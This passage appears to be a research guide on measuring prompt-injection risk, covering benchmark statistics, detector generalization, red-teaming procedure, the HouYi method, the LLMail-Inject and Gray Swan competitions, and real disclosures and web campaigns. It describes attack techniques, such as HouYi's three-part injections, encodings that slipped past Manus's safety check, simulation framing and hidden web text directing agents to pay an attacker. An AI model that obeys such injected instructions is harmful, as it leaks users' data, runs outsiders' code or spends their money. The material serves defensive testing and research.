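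*Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, from the newsletter tairc, recommends using fixed collections of known attacks for regression testing, but warns that passing one does not show that an application is broadly resistant to prompt injection.

### How to interpret a low success rate

AgentDojo's stock attack failed most of the time when Damianakis and Psounis replayed it on two current models as a baseline for AUTOPI, their automated red-teaming system. It succeeded in 10.4% of cases on Qwen3.6-35B, which anyone can download, and in 4.1% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. For comparison, they cite a success rate of 30.7% for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, in a different setup.

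The two current rates come from different sets of cases. Qwen was tested on nearly all 949 pairs, while Haiku was tested on 97, one for each user task with an injection task picked at random. Haiku's 4.1% is therefore four successful attacks, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. The mix of cases also differs. On the Slack, travel and banking cases alone, the rates were 24.6% for Qwen and 7.0% for Haiku, so only two or three of the 98 successful attacks on Qwen were in the office workspace, and none of those on Haiku were. The workspace makes up 59% of the full set but 41% of Haiku's sample, so the overall rates understate the gap between the models. For someone building a banking assistant on Qwen, the 24.6% rate is more relevant than the overall 10.4%.

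Some attacks may have failed because Qwen was unable to do the injected task. To allow for this, Damianakis and Psounis gave Qwen each injection task directly, as a user's request, up to 50 times. The share of cases in which it succeeded at least once is a rough upper limit on the success rate of any attack.

The assistant may also have dropped the passage that contained the attack. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SecFid*, point out that benchmarks which check only whether a model executed an injection cannot distinguish a model that processed the text carefully from one that silently dropped part of it. If a user asks for a translation of a suspicious email, an assistant that leaves out the suspicious sentence passes the security check but gives an incomplete translation.

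Suppose, however, that an assistant passes every one of the 949 cases for the right reason. If each case independently had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)⁹⁴⁹. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/949) ≈ 0.3%

After a perfect score, the upper limit on the true failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With 97 cases, the limit would be about 3%. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect score would be less than 5% likely.

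But AgentDojo's cases are not independent. The 949 pairs combine 97 user tasks with only 35 injection tasks, and a model's response depends partly on what the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks in 2024 rarely succeeded when the request was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Pairs that share an injection task will therefore tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to 35 independent cases, and the upper limit would be about 8%. The correct upper limit for a perfect score is between 0.3% and 8%, and a tester would need to model the dependence to narrow that range.

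More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks from the same set, and when the stock attack is replayed, that set contains one attack. Damianakis and Psounis also tried this attack on IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. A scenario counts as broken only if the attack meets every criterion, which often includes hiding the harmful action from the user. The stock attack broke none of the 41 on Qwen3.6-35B, which would put the upper limit on its success rate at 7% if the scenarios were independent. That limit covers only the stock attack. An adaptive attacker broke 16 of the same scenarios on the same model, or 39%.

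### Techniques that the benchmarks leave out

Adding user tasks and injection tasks does not make the attacks more varied. AgentDojo's stock attack uses 5 of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, so replaying it 949 times still tests only those five. AgentDojo comes with other templates, but Damianakis and Psounis found gaps in these too when they labelled the templates of thirteen benchmarks.

The table gives the percentage of each source's templates that use each class. InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn are, like AgentDojo, benchmarks for assistants that use tools. LLMail-Inject is the competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The last column counts the classes that appear in at least 5% of a source's templates.

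| Source (templates labelled) | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (19) | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent (105) | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ASB (2,000) | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AgentDyn (11) | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
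| AgentDojo (36) | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| LLMail-Inject (4,000) | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

The four agent benchmarks therefore each cover two to four of the six classes. None has a template that moves the request into a fiction, game or simulation. AgentDojo and AgentDyn together have only four templates that use obfuscation, all of which pass the attacker's request as data for a tool. In LLMail-Inject, 69% of the templates use obfuscation. The difference may be partly because that competition's defences included classifiers, which gave attackers a reason to hide their requests. But developers would also want to test applications that have a classifier in front of them.

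A missing class can hide an application's weakest point. Let *R_c* be the share of cases in which the application survives the best attacks of class *c*. A real attacker can choose any class, so the application is only as strong as the smallest *R_c*. If a tester tries only a subset *S* of the full set of classes *C*, then

min over *S* of *R_c* ≥ min over *C* of *R_c*

An application's worst result on the tested classes of attack matches its worst result on all classes only if the tested classes include one on which it is weakest. A replay score can overstate the application's security even further, because a stored template is seldom the best attack that someone could write within its class.

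*LongPIBench* reports that when Llama-3.1-8B summarized emails, the five attacks from 2023 succeeded 20% to 25% of the time, while an attack that falsely claimed authority succeeded 70% of the time. A developer who replayed only the five older attacks would have underestimated the application's exposure by a factor of almost three, and adding variants of those five would probably not have helped much.

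Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks list the classes they test and include several distinct templates for each, with extra templates for obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion, which existing collections neglect. Only two of the sources they labelled covered all six classes with genuine injections, and both are small. CyberSecEval has 154 templates, and the set from Greshake and colleagues has 20. For now, a developer who wants to replay attacks from every class must combine several sources.

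## How detectors built from known attacks do on unseen ones

Developers use collections of known attacks to test applications and to build detectors, which are filters that label text as an injection or as harmless. If a tester uses the same collection that the detector was built from, a high score is weak evidence that the detector will catch unseen attacks. A fairer test uses attacks from a different source and also measures how much harmless text the detector flags.

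### Rules, classifiers and probes

The simplest detectors search a text for suspicious phrases and output a match or a score. For example, a detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) adds 3.6 points for an attempt to override earlier instructions, 3.1 for a forged role label, and another 2.4 when both appear. It subtracts points from text that only discusses such attacks. Such a detector contains only the patterns its author knew or guessed.

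In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector that he develops. The 8,276 test attacks came from three published benchmarks that he had not used to design the rules. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only about 37% of subtle indirect injections, which look like ordinary task requests.

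Some detectors instead compare a text with stored attacks and flag it if it is similar enough, so they miss attacks that don't resemble any stored one. prompt-shield has a matcher that lines up two texts word by word and gives credit for synonyms, a method borrowed from software that compares DNA sequences. On a public test set from the company deepset, adding the matcher raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60.

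A trained text classifier is usually a small language model. Its developer trains it on thousands of texts labelled as malicious or harmless, adjusting it until its outputs fit the labels. For each new text, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the application blocks the text if the number exceeds a threshold. ProtectAI's classifier and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 both work this way. A classifier can recognize a paraphrased attack that matches no stored phrase. However, it learns anything that separates the malicious training texts from the harmless ones, including accidental differences that come from how people collected them.

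A probe uses the numbers that a language model computes internally while processing a text, called activations. It takes the list of activations *h* at one layer and one position in the text, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

A probe learns only the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled attacks, because the model has already learned to represent text. The probe needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model has to run a second, open model alongside it.

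### Withholding a whole dataset

Developers usually test a classifier or probe by shuffling all their examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this until every example has been used for testing. The test examples are new strings, but they come from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results overstate how well the detector would do on attacks from other datasets.

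If all the harmless texts in a test set were office emails and all the malicious ones came from a collection of jailbreaks, a detector that had learned only to recognize the layout of an email would score almost perfectly. In a real mailbox, it would miss every attack, because the attacks would look like emails too.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The tester trains the detector on every dataset but one, tests it on the one withheld, and repeats this for each dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to probes on four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using 18 datasets that held about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical system prompts, which left 17 to withhold.

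The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets withheld, so its chance of ranking a harmless text above an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, pooled AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in cross-validation than in leave-one-dataset-out testing.

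The averages don't show how much detection rates varied between datasets. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent without having trained on that dataset, but only 71% of those in LLMail-Inject. The probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for every model, so a developer could not have predicted these differences from those scores alone.

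Fomin then looked for features that depend on the dataset. Single activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that re-expresses them as a much longer list of features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. A feature *j* has a weight *w_j* in the full detector and a weight *w_j*^(−*i*) after retraining without dataset *i*. Its retention is the worst ratio between them:

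*r_j* = min over *i* of *w_j*^(−*i*) / *w_j*

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever datasets are present. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share ranged from 14% to 56% as Fomin moved the cutoff between 0.3 and 0.7. A separate classifier using these features correctly identified which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time.

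Fomin found that the shortcuts do not cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for the loss. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on withheld datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The signals that identify the dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, which would explain why none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

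Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can label their texts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they come from. That can't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two. Part of the gap may also come from a change of task, because Fomin's malicious texts include plain requests for harmful content, which a detector meant for injections doesn't need to catch. The Llama probe caught only 43% of such requests in the HarmBench dataset.

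Tests that developers write for their own detectors can overstate performance even more. Munirathinam built a detector that looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document. On 30 attacks he had generated with this detector in mind, the pattern rules alone caught 24, and the rules and the style detector together caught all 30. On 30 attacks in new documents, where the injected text matched the tone of its surroundings, the style detector alone caught none, and the full combination of detectors he used for that test caught 22.

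### Thresholds and settings

AUC measures how well a detector ranks texts, but an application has to block or pass each one, which requires a threshold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three released classifiers so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in the deepset collection, then used the same thresholds on other material. The table gives the results as percentages, and its injected documents come from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections.

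| Material | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M parameters | Prompt Guard 2, 22M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Direct injections (deepset) | 55 | 53 | 84 |
| Jailbreaks | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Documents with injected scams or misinformation | 65 | 22 | 90 |
| Documents with injected orders to encode, translate or restyle the output | 69 | 69 | 97 |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | |
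| Direct prompts (deepset) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Documents (BIPIA) | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Prompts with trigger words (NotInject) | 46 | 19 | 13 |

All three classifiers caught most jailbreaks and missed most injected instructions about the output. An attack counted as missed if it scored below the classifier's threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every missed attack had to be rated at least 97% likely to be harmless. This largely explains the high confidence that Biswas emphasizes, with the average missed attack rated 99% to 100% likely to be harmless.

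The raw scores are better evidence of the same problem. The larger Prompt Guard model gave the 150 injected instructions about the output an average score of about 0.003, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would have caught at most one of them. An application that sends only borderline cases to a person for review would not have sent these either.

The likely cause is that the classifiers respond more to harmful wording than to an instruction in the wrong place. When Biswas put harmlessly worded instructions inside documents, all three classifiers gave them average scores of 0.07 or less. ProtectAI's classifier had given the same instructions 0.52 when they stood alone. The classifiers may therefore miss an attack on the email assistant, because a request to forward some messages contains nothing that sounds harmful.

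Many of the attacks the detectors missed also worked. Biswas ran 210 of the injected documents on two small open models, and about two in five succeeded. ProtectAI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard let through 53% to 68% of the successful attacks, depending on the model.

A detector with a badly placed threshold is easier to fix than one that ranks texts badly. Biswas also asked a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each text contained an injection. At its fixed threshold, the model missed 80% of the injected instructions about the output and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, but its AUC on those instructions was 0.91. A lower threshold would have caught many more attacks with a modest increase in false alarms. ProtectAI's classifier had an AUC of 0.42 on the same material, which is worse than chance, so no threshold would have made it useful.

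When a language model is the judge, the result also depends on the wording of the question. Fomin tried four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% with 1.4% false alarms to 93% with 18.9% false alarms.

The best choice of detector also depends on the setting. Akinrele and Gowda trained several kinds of detector on the same 694 prompts and tested them on three collections from other sources. A fine-tuned language model did best at separating harmful requests from ordinary ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did best on injections mixed with NotInject's harmless prompts. On a larger benchmark of standard injections, a detector that combined a text's meaning with pattern rules had the highest overall classification score.

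The methods were trained on so few examples that their ranking may not hold for products trained on far more data. But Akinrele and Gowda also tested an existing product, LLM Guard, without retraining it. LLM Guard, which uses ProtectAI's classifier, was competitive on the standard injections. On the collection containing NotInject, it caught 0.3% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

### A detector that caught nearly everything

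At least one detector has done well on withheld attacks. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built AdvGuard to stop users from extracting an application's confidential system prompt. They withheld each of four families of extraction attack from training in turn. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks and raised no false alarms.

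These families were easy for AdvGuard to detect because they all consist of repeated requests with one goal. AdvGuard links similar queries in the same session and, once about 30 are linked, classifies the pattern of links. The classifier receives only the strength and arrangement of the links, so a new family with new wording still produces a familiar pattern. AdvGuard's first stage, which judges each query alone, caught only 69% of attacks in tests on conversations, but 95% or more on five other collections of extraction attempts.

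Nayan and colleagues withheld some families of attacks from training, but they drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same pool. The test set had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, about 1,000 of each, and zero false alarms in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. When they mixed attacks into WildChat, a varied collection of real conversations, AdvGuard's false-alarm rate was 3.4%.

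AdvGuard is good evidence that a detector can generalize to unseen attacks when they must all leave a common trace, in this case a series of queries. An attacker who sends the assistant a single email leaves no such series, and Nayan and colleagues exclude attacks that arrive only through documents or tools.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore" or "system". ProtectAI's classifier flagged 46% of them at the threshold that had given 1% false alarms on deepset's prompts. The synonym matcher helped prompt-shield catch more attacks, but it also raised prompt-shield's false alarms on NotInject from 3 prompts to 13, because a harmless request to see some instructions can resemble an attempt to extract the system prompt.

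Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AlignSentinel* that many detectors treat any instruction in outside text as an attack. But some instructions are what the user wanted, as when a grammar-checking tool advises a writing assistant to use simpler sentences. Ordinary email also contains many instructions.

The detector sorts text into three groups, based on whether it contains an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, an instruction that supports it, or no instruction. It uses the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each of the others. Text with a conflicting instruction tends to draw less on the user's request.

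Even a low false-alarm rate can swamp the true alarms. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents. Among 10,000 documents, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.95 malicious ones, or about 105 false alarms for every true one. The chance that a flagged document is an attack is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

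In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Catching every attack in the mailbox would barely help, because the detector would still raise 100 false alarms for each correct one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce that to about one false alarm for each correct one.

To show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm, by the same reasoning that limits what a perfect replay score can show. NotInject has 339 prompts, too few to show a rate much below 1%. The documents should also come from the application itself. The Llama probe flagged 17% of the Enron office emails when Fomin withheld that collection from training, but under 1% of a separate Enron sample when the collection was included.

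How much false alarms matter depends on what the application does with flagged text. An assistant that asks for approval before sending mail based on a flagged message can tolerate more false alarms than one that deletes the message. But a user who sees a hundred false alarms for each real attack will probably approve the attack too.

### What withheld attacks cannot replace

Withholding a dataset from training simulates attacks from a new source, with its own authors, formats and wording. It is a much better test than a random split, and it is quick to run on probes, which take minutes to retrain. Fomin notes that it can still understate the gap between performance on known and unseen attacks if the remaining datasets were built in a similar way.

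Testing a detector on a dataset withheld from training only weakly imitates testing it on a new technique. The strings and templates in the withheld dataset are usually new to the detector, but the training data may contain the same techniques. A developer could instead withhold every attack that uses a given technique, such as encoding the request. That would not work for the instruction manipulation class, because it appears in nearly every benchmark template and almost nothing would remain to train on.

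Another limitation is that withheld attacks were written to get past some other defence, or none, and the people who wrote them could not respond when this detector blocked them. An attacker who can test variants against the detector can revise the ones it blocks, and can also reuse any stored attacks it misses. The detection rate on withheld attacks is therefore closer to an upper limit on the rate against such an attacker than to an estimate of it.

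## How people look for unknown attacks

Human red-teamers looking for unknown attacks study one application closely and use each failure to decide what to try next.

### The procedure

Red-teamers attacking the email assistant would first list the places where outsiders' text enters the prompt, such as message bodies, subject lines, attachments and calendar invitations. They would also list what the assistant can do, such as send mail, delete it or load an image from a web address. They would then pair entries from the two lists to get specific goals, such as using a calendar invitation to make the assistant forward a message.

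They then try documented attacks. When one fails, they guess why. The assistant may never have opened the email, a detector may have blocked it, or the model may have read the request and ignored it. The model may also have obeyed but sent the message to the wrong address. They change the attack based on the likely explanation, and might reword the email if a detector blocked it or state the address more clearly if the model got it wrong.

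It helps red-teamers to change one thing at a time. If they reword a request and move it to an attachment in the same attempt, they won't know which change mattered. They record failures as well as successes, along with the exact text, model version and settings. They also rerun successful attacks to see how often they work.

Finally, the red-teamers confirm that the harm occurred. An assistant may report forwarding a message that it never sent, so they check whether the message arrived.

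### HouYi, an early example

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), who are not the group that built Open-Prompt-Injection, followed much of this procedure on commercial services. They began with ten applications, two from each of five categories, including chatbots, writing assistants and code assistants. They took three kinds of direct injection from earlier work: a plain added command, special characters such as line breaks, and an order to ignore what came before. They combined these with three simple requests and tried each attack five times.

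The documented attacks had little success on the ten applications. Two chatbots answered the attackers' questions, which is their normal function. A tool that generates web pages returned a page containing the words the attackers had asked for, which is also close to its normal function. The attacks failed on the other seven applications. Liu, Deng and colleagues summarize this as partial success on two of the ten.

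They found three reasons for the failures. Some applications gave the user's text to the model as material to analyse, so the model analysed the command instead of following it. For example, a decision-making assistant rephrased each input, which removed the special characters, and then weighed the pros and cons of the result. Other applications accepted or displayed only text in a certain format. Others worked in several steps with time limits, and a hijacked reply could take too long to appear.

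In an experiment on the web-page tool, adding an instruction about how to format the answer made a failing attack look likely to succeed. This supported the explanation about format. The model had probably been following the attack's instructions all along, but the application hadn't displayed the result.

They used these findings to develop HouYi, a method that builds an injection from three parts. The first resembles normal input. The second marks a break, for example by switching languages or by appearing to conclude the application's task. The third contains the attacker's request, in a form and length that the application will display. The idea comes from SQL injection, in which the attacker's text closes one database command so that the database runs the rest as a new one. The researchers used a language model to help infer each application's purpose, write the parts and assess the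 replies, and they checked the successes by hand.

HouYi worked on 31 of 36 applications, and ten vendors confirmed the weakness, including the maker of the note-taking service Notion. Three of the five applications where it failed used models specialized for narrow tasks.

The 36 applications included the original ten, and eight of those ten were vulnerable to HouYi. This comparison slightly favors HouYi, because getting a chatbot to write a sorting program now counted as a success. Without the two chatbots, the number of vulnerable applications still rose from at most one to six of the remaining eight.

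When the researchers tried to extract confidential instructions, they had to do extra work to check that the results were real, since a model may invent instructions. After extracting a prompt from Writesonic, a writing assistant, they used it to build a copy of the application. The copy gave very similar answers, and Writesonic's developers confirmed the leak.

### The hijacking exercise of January 2025

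Commercial applications change without notice, so nobody can now repeat the HouYi tests exactly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), instead compared old and new attacks in AgentDojo. The institute attacked an assistant running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

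Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random selection of the user tasks in the office workspace, then tested them on the workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Because the test used different user tasks, the new attacks can't have worked merely by exploiting quirks of the tasks used to write them. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments.

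The red-teamers wrote the attacks for this model, so the 81% success rate is weak evidence of how often they would succeed on another. But a real attacker can also write attacks for a specific model, and a developer who had only replayed the existing attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeating an attack. Across five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. Nearly every attempt must therefore have failed in some cases. In those cases, an attacker would do better to rewrite the text than to send it again.

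### A competition against a defended mailbox

A small team of experts may share blind spots, so several research groups, including Nasr and colleagues, have run public competitions. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drew 839 participants and 461,640 submissions between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user whose assistant could read and send mail. Each email had to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. In one version, the message had to include a profit forecast from elsewhere in the mailbox.

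The first phase had 40 challenges, one for each combination of four mailbox setups, two models and five defences. The first defence was a commercial text classifier, and the second was a separate language model acting as a judge. The third, TaskTracker, was a probe that checked for a change in the model's activations after it read the emails. The fourth, spotlighting, marked the emails as outside text and added an instruction not to follow any instructions in them. The fifth combined the other four.

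Participants knew how the defences worked but not the system prompt or the exact name of the mail-sending tool. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, but they learned which stages each submission had passed. This feedback helped them work out why an attack had failed.

Fewer than 1% of the 371,000 submissions in the first phase passed every stage. The table shows what happened to the roughly 362,000 emails that reached the assistant's prompt.

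| Stage reached | Undetected emails | Detected emails |
|---|---|---|
| In the assistant's prompt | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the mail-sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Message was correct too | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The detected emails would have achieved the attacker's goal 12% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that attackers had to trade success at hijacking the model against success at evading detection. Spotlighting may also explain some of the gap, because it prevents the tool call instead of detecting the email, and it stopped almost every attack on one of the two models in the longer mailboxes.

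Many of the attacks resembled ordinary business email. In one successful email, the attacker posed as a colleague in trouble with the boss and promised pizza and beer in return for help. Text classifiers did worst of the detection defences, probably because real office email is also full of requests.

For the second phase, the organizers added a blocklist that rejected attacks from the first phase and paraphrases of them. Participants therefore had to find new wording, though they could still use old techniques. The organizers also improved the detectors and the system prompt. No submission in this phase beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. This is encouraging, but the phase lasted only five weeks, and the organizers changed too many things at once to tell which changes helped.

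Attacks from the competition also worked on models that had not been in it. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them, the attacks triggered the mail-sending tool 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. They also succeeded 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, although attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded against it less than 5% of the time.

### The competition that produced IPI Arena

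*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of models, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models from 2025 in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved assistants with tools, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

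In most scenarios, an attack had to cause harm and stay hidden from the user. In one, the user asks whether any email is urgent. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. A program checked the assistant's actions, and a language model judged whether its final reply gave the attack away.

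Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate by model ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even on Opus, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the main rounds. For someone deploying an agent, the 35% is more informative than the 0.5%, because an attacker can reuse an attack once it works.

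The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants hadn't run out of attacks when the competition ended. More time would probably have brought more successes, though not necessarily in new scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues then chose 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus had success rates between 44% and 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. A red team can therefore find attacks that work on more models by targeting the most resistant model it can access, although 44 attacks is a small sample.

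One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Replaying the templates of the four agent benchmarks would have missed the weakness, because they lack this framing. People had long used simulations in jailbreaks, so the idea was not new.

The competition's scenarios became the IPI Arena benchmark. The competition's organizers released the scenarios and testing software but kept most of the attack texts private, releasing only 95 that had worked on Qwen3 VL and on no closed model. Outside testers therefore have to supply new attacks, as Damianakis and Psounis did. Developers received the attacks on their own models, so they know about these attacks but the public does not.

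### How the rules affect the results

Neither competition penalized failed attempts, so participants could try rough drafts, and every draft that failed lowered the success rate. Gray Swan's participants could also read the model's reply before deciding whether to ask for a judgment. They asked for 67,634 judgments, and 12.8% of the judged attacks succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

The LLMail-Inject organizers awarded more points for harder challenges and for solving a challenge early. Participants therefore had good reason to reuse a successful trick quickly on other challenges instead of looking for a new one. The success rate per submission partly reflects where teams chose to spend their effort. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to count the share of teams that eventually solved each challenge. When attackers had to steal the profit forecast from GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams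 that tried beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge, and 17% beat all the defences together. These shares are far higher than the success rate per submission, which was below 1%.

Limiting the number of attempts would have changed the ranking of attackers and probably the ranking of defences. Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the text classifier and 506 before first beating the judge. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and a few teams with thousands of attempts raised them considerably. Even so, a limit of 100 submissions would have made the judge look much stronger.

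Whether real attackers face such a cap depends on the application. Someone who sends a hundred suspicious emails to one company may alert its staff. But anyone can open an account with a public email assistant and practise on their own mailbox.

Attackers in the two competitions also had different information. Gray Swan's participants saw the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew which action to cause, and the organizers asked vendors to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack, but the limit applies only to that setting and those participants, since better attackers might have succeeded more often. About 50 of the 464 participants accounted for 88% of the activity, so the search was much narrower than the total suggests.

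### Discovery outside organized tests

Researchers also examine products independently and report the attacks they find to the vendor. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security group Salt Labs did this in 2026 with Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus flagged it as malicious, but its response indicated that it had started to follow the instruction before a safety check intervened.

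Researchers at Salt Labs looked for a way to hide a dangerous instruction from the check in Manus. They tried several encodings until a rarely used one got through. They then used a harmless piece of code to confirm that the attack could run code on the server. Manus warned the user, but only after the code had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such reports, and the attack no longer works.

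Encoding a request is a listed technique, so the general technique was known, but this particular encoding was new to the safety check. The most serious discovery was that reading an email could lead Manus to run an outsider's code.

Other disclosures also combine an old technique with a newly discovered consequence. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison calls an attack on the email assistant Superhuman "classic". An injected email made the assistant leak the contents of dozens of sensitive messages. This worked because the application allowed images from a Google address that also hosted Google Forms, which can store any data sent in a request. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

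In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of reports on AI products, which Willison collected in *The Summer of Johann*. In Cursor, a code editor, an attacker could send data out through the diagram feature. Amp, a coding agent, could change its own configuration after reading an injection. To find flaws like these, a researcher has to know how the application handles links, images and files. Trying more wordings on the model alone would not reveal them.

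### What attackers use on the open web

The attacks described so far all came from testers. Researchers have also scanned public web pages to see what injections other people plant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. The researchers picked out possible injections and then checked them. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the scan found over 12,000 injections, or about one for every 100,000 addresses.

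Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search. Most of the text that first looked like an injection was harmless, such as research papers and articles about the problem. Even so, Google measured a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. This figure comes from one company's count of web pages and doesn't measure how many assistants obeyed the injections. Google left social media for a separate study.

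The attackers mostly used old methods. Google's researchers told SecurityWeek that they had seen few advanced attacks, and little use even of the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. Attackers commonly hide the text by shrinking it to a single pixel or making it almost transparent. Help Net Security reported that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

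Two campaigns discovered by the security company Zscaler also relied on familiar deception. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them. One page posed as software documentation. Text hidden from human visitors told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Another site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real DeBank site.

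Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two others classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real site for comparison. An attacker who plants text for any agent that visits can profit even if only a few follow it, so attackers have little reason to invent new methods while old ones still work on some models.

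The scans are nevertheless weak evidence that new techniques are rare. Google searched for known injection patterns, so it could have missed an attack built in an unfamiliar way. Any method of picking candidates from a billion pages will favour text that is recognizable as an injection. Web scans also can't find attacks sent by private email, as EchoLeak was.

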